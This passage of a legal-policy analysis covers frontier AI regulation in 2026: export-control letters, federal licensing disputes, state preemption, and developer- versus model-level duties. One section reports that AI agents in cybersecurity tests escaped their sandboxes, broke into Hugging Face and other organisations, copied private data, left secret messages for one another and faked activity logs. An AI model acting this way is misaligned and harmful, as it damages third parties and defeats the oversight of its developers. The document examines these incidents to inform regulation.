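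Such a letter binds a company that declines to join the voluntary framework. BIS can send it before a launch or long afterwards. The letter can also affect internal use, because many frontier developers employ foreign researchers. If BIS had sent one about the example model in August, between the end of training and the launch, the developer would have had to cut off its foreign researchers' access to the model. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

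Export controls still leave large gaps. They don't stop American staff from training a model or using it inside the company, and a developer that could verify nationality could keep serving American customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the controls are also of little use once a model's weights are public, because the developer no longer controls who has them.

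### The disputed legal basis

The department cited two legal grounds in its letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS rule on the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is a poor basis for excluding foreign nationals of every country, regardless of how they use the model.

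Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, because the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the agency lacked it.

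The government's best reply is that access gives away the technology little by little, because foreign laboratories can distil a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because of how BIS treats ordinary software. BIS doesn't count giving a program's executable version to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

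Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That theory could justify controls on those answers, but the department restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers. To defend the wider ban, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. If a court accepted controls only on the weights, BIS could still keep foreign employees away from the weights of an unreleased model, but it couldn't stop the developer from offering the model to customers abroad over the internet. BIS would then have more power during internal use than at release.

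Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a judge to rule on the challenge.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models because it sets standards, decides who may have the models and determines when they can go on sale. Conner also argues that the administration's action against Anthropic serves as a threat to any developer that refuses a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called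 the system the worst version of licensing because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

The government denies that it licenses models. The order contains a disclaimer, and the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight, which it called overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. Sacks presented the export control as a last resort against one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to use it on comparable models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

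The term "licensing" was accurate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between 12 and 30 June, because Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use them. It fits GPT-5.6 less clearly. Nobody had forbidden OpenAI to launch that model, and the voluntary framework was still five weeks from completion. But OpenAI had just seen the government restrict access to a competitor's two best models, so it had good reason to treat an official request as an instruction.

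There is little evidence about later models. In a lawsuit over public records, the government has listed 28 messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore still involved in deciding who got early access more than two months after the dispute with Anthropic ended. The list doesn't show whether officials have delayed or refused any public release since GPT-5.6.

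Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Both proposals would give developers a known procedure, whereas BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without publishing the standard a model must meet.

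### What remains undisclosed

The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was finished. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September.

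On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations, among other grounds. It also withheld a draft executive order from May, which it identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority.

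The public therefore doesn't know how capable a model must be to be covered, which companies take part, or what happens if officials find a serious problem during the 30 days. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect testing abroad, such as the British review of Fable 5.

Detailed cyber benchmarks could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. Hiding the basic rule for which models are covered is harder to justify. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

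### Attempts to displace the state laws

The administration has also tried to remove state AI rules. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force.

Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The government needs either an act of Congress that overrides the law or a court ruling against it. After the Justice Department brought its first case in late April, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list.

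The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, the only state law Trump singled out in the December order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado was compelling companies to discriminate by race and sex, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument wouldn't work against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, which concern catastrophic risks.

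Manatt named SB 53 as a possible target of a government challenge on free-speech grounds. The theory Manatt describes is aimed at state rules on what a model may output, but SB 53 regulates what a company must disclose about its safety practices. The government would have to argue that requiring companies to publish a safety framework or a transparency report is unconstitutional compelled speech.

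Congress could suspend the state duties more directly. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

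If the draft became law, which state duties survived would depend largely on the meaning of "development". The duties to have a framework when training starts and to provide summaries of internal use look like rules on development. A state could argue that the report due at deployment is a rule on release and so survives. Developers could answer that all three state laws identify the companies they cover by training compute, so each law targets development as a whole. On either reading, the earliest state duties would be the most at risk of preemption.

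In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to pass legislation. By early December, no federal statute had displaced the three state laws.

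## Testing and internal use before release: what the laws reached when AI agents escaped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

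### Which models were on the market

Five models took part in these incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had been supplying GPT-5.6 to selected partners since 26 June, about two weeks before the intrusion. GPT-5.6 was on the EU market by then only if a customer in the Union already had access.

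Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research test model. They took place between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure doesn't date each incident separately, so it doesn't show whether the company was already selling Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 when the tests ran.

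| Model | Part in the incidents | Market status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion | Internal only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took part in the Hugging Face intrusion | Available to selected partners |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reached one organisation | Commercial model, but timing unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reached one organisation | Commercial model, but timing unclear |
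| Anthropic's research test model | Reached one organisation | Internal only |

### The EU inquiry

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August without naming the recipients. Some developers didn't get one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

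On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, opened the meeting. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). They covered, among other subjects, whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

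In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules, but again named no company. The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

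The Commission may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected EU-based organisations. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

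Formal proceedings could end in a fine. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets the procedure. Companies get access to the file and can answer preliminary findings in writing.

The Commission would have difficulty fining either company for the incidents because they happened before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine. The duties had already applied for a year, so a company could have breached them in July, but it could object that a fine for that breach would be retroactive. Both companies could also cite the AI Office's promise of leniency to signatories of the code of practice during that year. The Commission would have a stronger case over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that a company had not corrected.

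### The research exemption, clause by clause

Article 2(6) exempts a model from the AI Act if the developer built it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI's internal research model is the best candidate, since the company never meant to sell it. But OpenAI says it runs these evaluations partly to decide which safeguards its models need for deployment. That purpose is commercial, which makes the words "sole" and "scientific" hard to satisfy. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that ordinary commercial testing belongs under Article 2(8). GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 can't qualify under Article 2(6), because their developers built them to sell.

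Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The text supports him on the two internal models, but his statement is too broad for a model already on the market, because the exclusion has ended by then. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July falls outside the exclusion if at least one business in the Union could already use the model. OpenAI had weakened the model's refusals for the test, but that probably makes no difference, because the Commission treats later versions by the same developer as the same model.

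Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay in a closed environment, so this exception gives the Commission little help, even where an agent reached a real company's servers.

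An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different theory. The Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the intrusion affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but the act's duties depend on supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer whose agent escapes has not thereby supplied it to anyone. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. The official could argue more narrowly that an attack on a stranger's servers is no longer a "testing activity", so the exclusion does not apply outside the test environment. Even then, the Commission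 would need a provision that imposes a duty on the developer of an unreleased model. The official's promise also fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, under which developers are expected to assess risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including training.

The definition in Article 3(63) raises the same problem, because it excludes from "general-purpose AI model" any models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If OpenAI's research model isn't a general-purpose AI model, none of the duties in Chapter V apply to it. The exception can't be quite that wide, because Article 52 requires notice of some models that are still in training, but it remains the strongest textual defence for a model that stays inside the company.

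The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product on the EU market, the Commission could argue that the research model was already on the market. A developer could also use this interpretation to claim the extension to August 2027 if the model it was testing came from the same run as a product released before August 2025.

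### A failed test as evidence about a model on sale

The Commission may be able to act on the incidents without regulating the tests themselves. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is safest for models already on the market. Article 55 requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and no research exemption removes that duty once a model is on the market. A test incident can then be evidence that the developer had misjudged the model its customers were using.

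If OpenAI had concluded in its risk assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to attack outside systems without instructions, and the July test showed otherwise, the Commission could ask whether the original conclusion was reasonable and how quickly OpenAI revised it. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, and that the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance. That suggests a weakness in how the company passed on warnings, which could also affect its released models.

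The companies have a good reply, because both ran the tests with fewer safeguards than customers get, in order to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the tests may reveal a dangerous ability without showing that the product was unsafe. The Commission would have to show that the company had overlooked the ability, or had relied too heavily on safeguards that someone might bypass or remove.

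This argument is harder to apply to the internal research models. An incident with one of them can alert a developer to similar risks in its products, and the code of practice requires signatories to reopen an assessment when a serious incident undermines it. But that duty protects people from the model on sale, without requiring the company to contain the unreleased one.

### Internal use that counts as market placement

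Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the European Commission's test, internal use that fails either condition counts as placing the model on the market.

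Suppose the developer of the example model finishes training in July and plans a public launch on 1 December. In August it starts using the model to check every request to its existing European chatbot, which can't operate without those checks. The model is now essential to a service, so in the Commission's view it is on the market four months before its launch, and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply. If researchers only used the model to summarise papers, the chatbot would not depend on it, and the model would not yet be on the market. Using it to rank applicants for a job in Dublin would put it on the market, because that affects people's rights.

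Using a model to write code is harder to classify. A developer whose new model writes most of its product's code could argue that the model is useful but not essential, because an older model or human engineers could do the work. The Commission could reply that the company no longer works that way. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and many companies will face this question.

Recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On a strong reading, this gives frontier developers no exemption for using a model internally, even to summarise papers. A developer would answer that an obligation is "relevant" only once the act applies, and that a recital can't create a duty by itself. The research exclusion later in the recital covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A developer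 that tests a model and also uses it to run customer support would have trouble relying on that exclusion.

None of this easily covers the summer's tests. A cybersecurity evaluation isn't essential to a customer's service in the way a live filter is. The Hugging Face intrusion may have affected people's rights, since the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. But the Commission's criterion concerns the process for which the company used the model, and an accident is hard to describe as such a process.

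### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, including models they have never deployed, so it has no general exemption for testing. The text published by Counsel Stack defines four kinds of critical safety incident, most of which require serious harm.

| Critical safety incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
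|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No reported injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | No reported harm on that scale | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | Control lost, but no reported injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

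SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so an agent can break into another company and steal its data without causing a reportable incident under the first three parts of the law's definition.

The branch on deception comes closer to applying, but it exempts "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exception, which appears only in this branch and covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability. According to Mission Local's account of a METR report, the agents also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like subverting the developer's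 monitoring.

OpenAI could still argue that its agents were only trying to cheat on a test, and the state would have to show that their deception materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would help the state, but a warning about future models doesn't prove that this one increased the risk. Anthropic has a simpler defence, because it had told its models they had no internet access when they did, and it found no deliberate attempt to escape.

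A state official told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI hack fell below the reporting threshold. That was 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports, so the evidence about the logs was not yet public. The state's emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Lawmakers may have expected the law to cover more incidents. A California State Senate press release from Senator Wiener's office had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning the injuries that the enacted text requires.

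Other SB 53 duties may have applied, such as following a published safety framework and sending summaries of risks from internal use to the state. But Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI invokes older, general laws. A legal nonprofit has also sued the company under California's computer crime law, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies in October, according to Bot Mutiny. General laws like these don't depend on whether a model is on sale.

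### Laws that were not in force or do not cover testing

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not yet in force in the summer of 2026, since both start in January 2027. South Korea's act was in force. Its safety duties cover a system's whole life, but only if the system meets all three conditions in the decree. The ministry was still consulting on the notice that would define a safety incident. China's Interim Measures exempt models that a company uses only for research or internal purposes.

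In the United States, Trump had revoked Biden's order, which would have required reports on the models' red-team tests but not on containment. The voluntary federal framework was unfinished in July, and export controls don't govern how American staff test a model.

### Whether to extend duties to internal use

The Hugging Face intrusion supports Kwon and Casper's criticism of rules tied to market entry, because the model that did most of the damage had no outside users. The victim's losses are the same whether or not the model has been released. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, people would call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

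The incidents also showed how much the public depends on voluntary disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs only after OpenAI's public disclosure, and at least two of the three organisations its models entered had not noticed. Without that review, the organisations might never have learned what happened. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

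Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, also wants compulsory audits. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but restricted them to an 18-day period ending on 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A company that controls the scope of an investigation can exclude the period when it missed the warnings, which in this case began in May.

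Opponents can fairly answer that regulation might discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities. Anthropic points out that developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do, and that an accurate test may require weaker safeguards. A company might run fewer hard tests if every failure drew scrutiny from a regulator. Extra controls can also slow research, as OpenAI says happened with those it introduced after the incident.

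That is a strong argument against requiring approval for each experiment, but a much weaker one against a duty to contain the experiment. Anthropic concluded that test environments need the same security as its other systems, and that checking for internet access and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A company can take both precautions and still give the model a difficult test.

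Scannell told Euronews that the AI Act "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He objects to regulators filling that gap by stretching the words of a law that carries large fines. His objection is a good reason for EU legislators to amend the act, though it doesn't show that they should leave testing unregulated.

U.S. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047, because he prefers federal rules. He wants a federal AI safety institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. State lawmakers can reply that Congress has passed no such law. Alex Bores, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, compares the problem to national security, where governments plan for an attack before it happens.

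Hacking and negligence laws may not give companies enough reason to be careful. They can compensate victims and punish careless developers, but usually only after the damage is done, and only if someone discovers who caused it. A duty to report any unauthorised access to outside systems would fill that gap with little extra work, because the company must investigate such an event anyway. SB 53 could include this duty without lowering the threshold for other kinds of incident.

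Rules on internal use as a whole would be harder to write. "Internal use" covers both an engineer asking a model to tidy a spreadsheet and a thousand agents with access to the company's servers. California lets developers decide when use is "extensive", while the EU's standard is whether the use is essential to a service. Neither standard depends on whether the model can escape. A rule based on a model's access to the internet, credentials and other systems would fit that danger better, and it could apply from the day a test begins.

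## Duties that follow the developer and duties that follow the model

A developer-level duty starts when a company qualifies and continues whatever the company builds next, while a model-level duty, such as the transparency report, starts again with each model. When OpenAI's unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face, the EU's case depended on whether that model was on the market. That question does not arise for California's duty to follow a published safety framework, because the duty attaches to the company.

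The difference matters most for a company's second frontier model. If the developer of the example model starts planning a successor in January, it must already have a framework in place, even if no one has chosen the new model's size. Its transparency report on the successor may not be due for another year.

South Korea and China attach most of their duties to something else again, a finished system or a service to the public.

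| Law | Follows the developer | Follows each model | Follows a system or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on large computing clusters | Reports on training, weights and red-team tests | None |
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy | Notification, documentation, training summary, Article 55 duties | Rules for high-risk and other AI systems |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework | Evaluations, full assessment, model report | None |
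| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Local representative for large foreign companies | None | Article 32 safety duties, high-impact AI duties, labelling |
| California, New York and Illinois | Framework, internal-use summaries, disclosure statement (not California), yearly audit (Illinois) | Transparency report | None |
| China's filing rules | None | None | Security assessment and filing |
| US federal measures of 2026 | None | Voluntary early access, export-control letters about named models | None |

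The duties in the state laws depend on the model more than the table suggests. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the internal-use summaries are limited to the same models. These duties fall on the company, but they cover only its models trained using more than 10^26 operations.

### A start-up with little revenue

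Suppose a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product trains the example model. All three states treat the start-up as a frontier developer. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report if it deploys the model. It has too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer, so it does not need a framework or have to send internal-use summaries, and the main penalty clauses do not apply to it. If the start-up keeps the model for internal use and has no reportable incident, the states may never learn that the model exists.

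Revenue makes no difference in the EU or South Korea. The start-up would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in the EU, and it would have the same Article 55 duties as Google.

California's legislature wanted to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier". It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53*, a California Assembly committee analysis. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold protects firms that can't afford compliance staff. But a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is hardly behind the frontier, and if it can pay about $84 million for the computing in one training run, it can afford to write a framework.

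*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on federal proposals, calls a similar gap in an earlier draft the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The commentary says the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, closes the gap because its transparency and incident-reporting duties have no revenue floor. The three states already require much the same of small frontier developers. The bill would require a safety framework only from companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. If a company must meet both conditions to be covered, a laboratory with no revenue would still not need a framework.

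### When a developer becomes large

The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can release a frontier model before the heavier duties apply. Suppose a company earns $300 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028. It trains the example model in the summer of 2028 and launches it on 1 December. The company doesn't count as large at any point in 2028, so it can leave the risk assessments out of its transparency report.

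The company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, a month after the launch. On that day it needs a framework in all three states and a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois. Illinois's 90-day allowance for newly large developers covers only the yearly audit, according to the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, so the company must start hiring auditors from 1 April. It can see its revenue rising during 2028 and prepare.

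An established company gets no such delay. If it earned more than $500 million last year and starts its first frontier training run on 1 June, it becomes large that day, and in Illinois the audit duty follows on 30 August. The states also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A start-up would therefore seem to become large as soon as a large company buys it, but not if that company only makes a minority investment.

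A company also stops counting as large the January after its revenue falls below the threshold, even if millions of people still use its frontier model.

### A large company with a model below the threshold

If a large frontier developer trains its next model with 8 × 10^25 operations, it still needs a framework for its older models, but the framework doesn't have to cover the new one. The developer also doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it launches the new model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report safety incidents involving such models but don't require it.

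The EU's lower threshold catches this model, since it is eight times above 10^25 FLOP. South Korea's does not.

A smaller model can be among the most capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding months after o1 came out. They think it unlikely that OpenAI's mini models used more than 10^26 operations in training. State legislators could cover such models by extending a large developer's framework to any of its models that might pose a catastrophic risk, whatever their training compute.

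### A small model distilled from a large one

Suppose a developer uses the example model to generate training answers for a small model, which takes 10^24 FLOP, and then trains the small model on them with another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European Commission's counting rules, which leave out the larger model's own training, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold, so the Commission would have to designate the small model before the duties for systemic risk applied. The model is also far below the American and Korean thresholds.

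The clause on distilled models that New York repealed in 2026 would have covered the small model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the clause applied above a computing cost of $5 million, which is about 7 × 10^24 operations at Heim and Koessler's rental price. The small model's computing cost was $5.6 million.

The developer could also make a small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what remains. Because the state laws count the original training run as well as later training, the cut-down model would probably still be a frontier model, though it might be no more capable than the distilled one. Legal coverage then depends on how the developer made the model, which is a poor indicator of its danger.

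### A company that modifies another company's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, so it could decide a particular case differently.

The example model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is 4 × 10^25. A company that trains the model further with 3 × 10^25 FLOP stays below that threshold, even though it uses three times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model. A company that uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider. Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification, so it can add to the existing documentation instead of rewriting it. But because the modified model has systemic risk, the company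 must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the cutoff at one third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That is a twelfth of the actual cutoff for the example model. A company planning to use 10^25 FLOP would exceed the substitute cutoff but not the actual one, so it has good reason to ask the original developer for the compute figure.

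The US states count computing differently. Any modified version of the example model is itself a frontier model, but in California and New York a modifier probably doesn't become a frontier developer until its own computing reaches about 10^26 operations. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a separate, lower and fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*.

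| Compute used to modify the example model | EU guidelines | Vetoed SB 1047 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Illinois's law is harder to classify. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original training run. The state could therefore argue that even a light modification makes a company a frontier developer. In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen proposed a clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that would have freed the original developer from responsibility for an unaffiliated company's version, and made that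 company a frontier developer if it met the definition for the version it created. The final act has no such clause.

The rules diverge most for a model just under the American threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. Under California law, the result is a frontier model, but probably neither company is a frontier developer. In the EU, the original developer has duties for its own model, and the second company has none because it used less than a third of the original training compute. South Korea's draft notice would make the second company responsible if the system met the other conditions.

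All these tests measure the size of a modification rather than its effect, although a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The high thresholds exempt the thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only license, host or build on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. The same reading seems to exempt a company that buys a frontier model outright and runs it without further training. The seller would have to renew its disclosure statement, but the buyer would not have to follow a framework.

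### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They offer the figure as an illustration. Because the test counts planned spending, it would cover a well-funded start-up that planned to spend that much, even if it had no revenue and had not yet begun its first large training run.

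One argument for attaching duties to the developer is that many dangers don't come from the properties of one model, so rules that apply model by model would miss them. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine a skilled AI agent that knows little about biology with a weaker model that knows a great deal about it.

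Supporters of duties that follow the developer compare AI companies to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. Medicines, which Kwon and Casper propose as a pattern for earlier duties on AI, change slowly enough for a regulator to approve them one at a time.

A company-level law would also avoid the need to define a "new model". A covered developer could report at regular intervals on the dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models, and again before a major decision likely to increase capability greatly. This would suit products that change every few weeks, but someone would still have to judge which decisions are major. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that hard measurement questions would remain, but argue that these come from the technology and not from an artificial legal boundary.

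Companies might try to avoid the spending test by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Their test covers work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which accountants may find harder to apply than a count of operations. But with the threshold at $1 billion a year, few companies would be close enough to it for this to matter.

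### The case for regulating the model

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, makes the practical case for training compute, which officials can define, measure and verify fairly easily. Caputo (2025) adds that governments could use it to predict roughly what a planned run would produce and prepare for the risks. They couldn't predict this for a particular run from a company's annual spending. But Caputo also sees growing evidence that the period in which pre-training drove progress is ending, which would make predictions based on training compute less useful.

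The Center for Data Innovation would still define coverage by model, but would replace compute with capabilities relevant to the risks, under a standard that a federal body would update. This would cover o3-mini or a distilled model if it were dangerous enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a developer would then have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding them would bring it under the law. Mandatory testing could counter this, but legislators would need some other criterion, such as compute or spending, to decide who must test.

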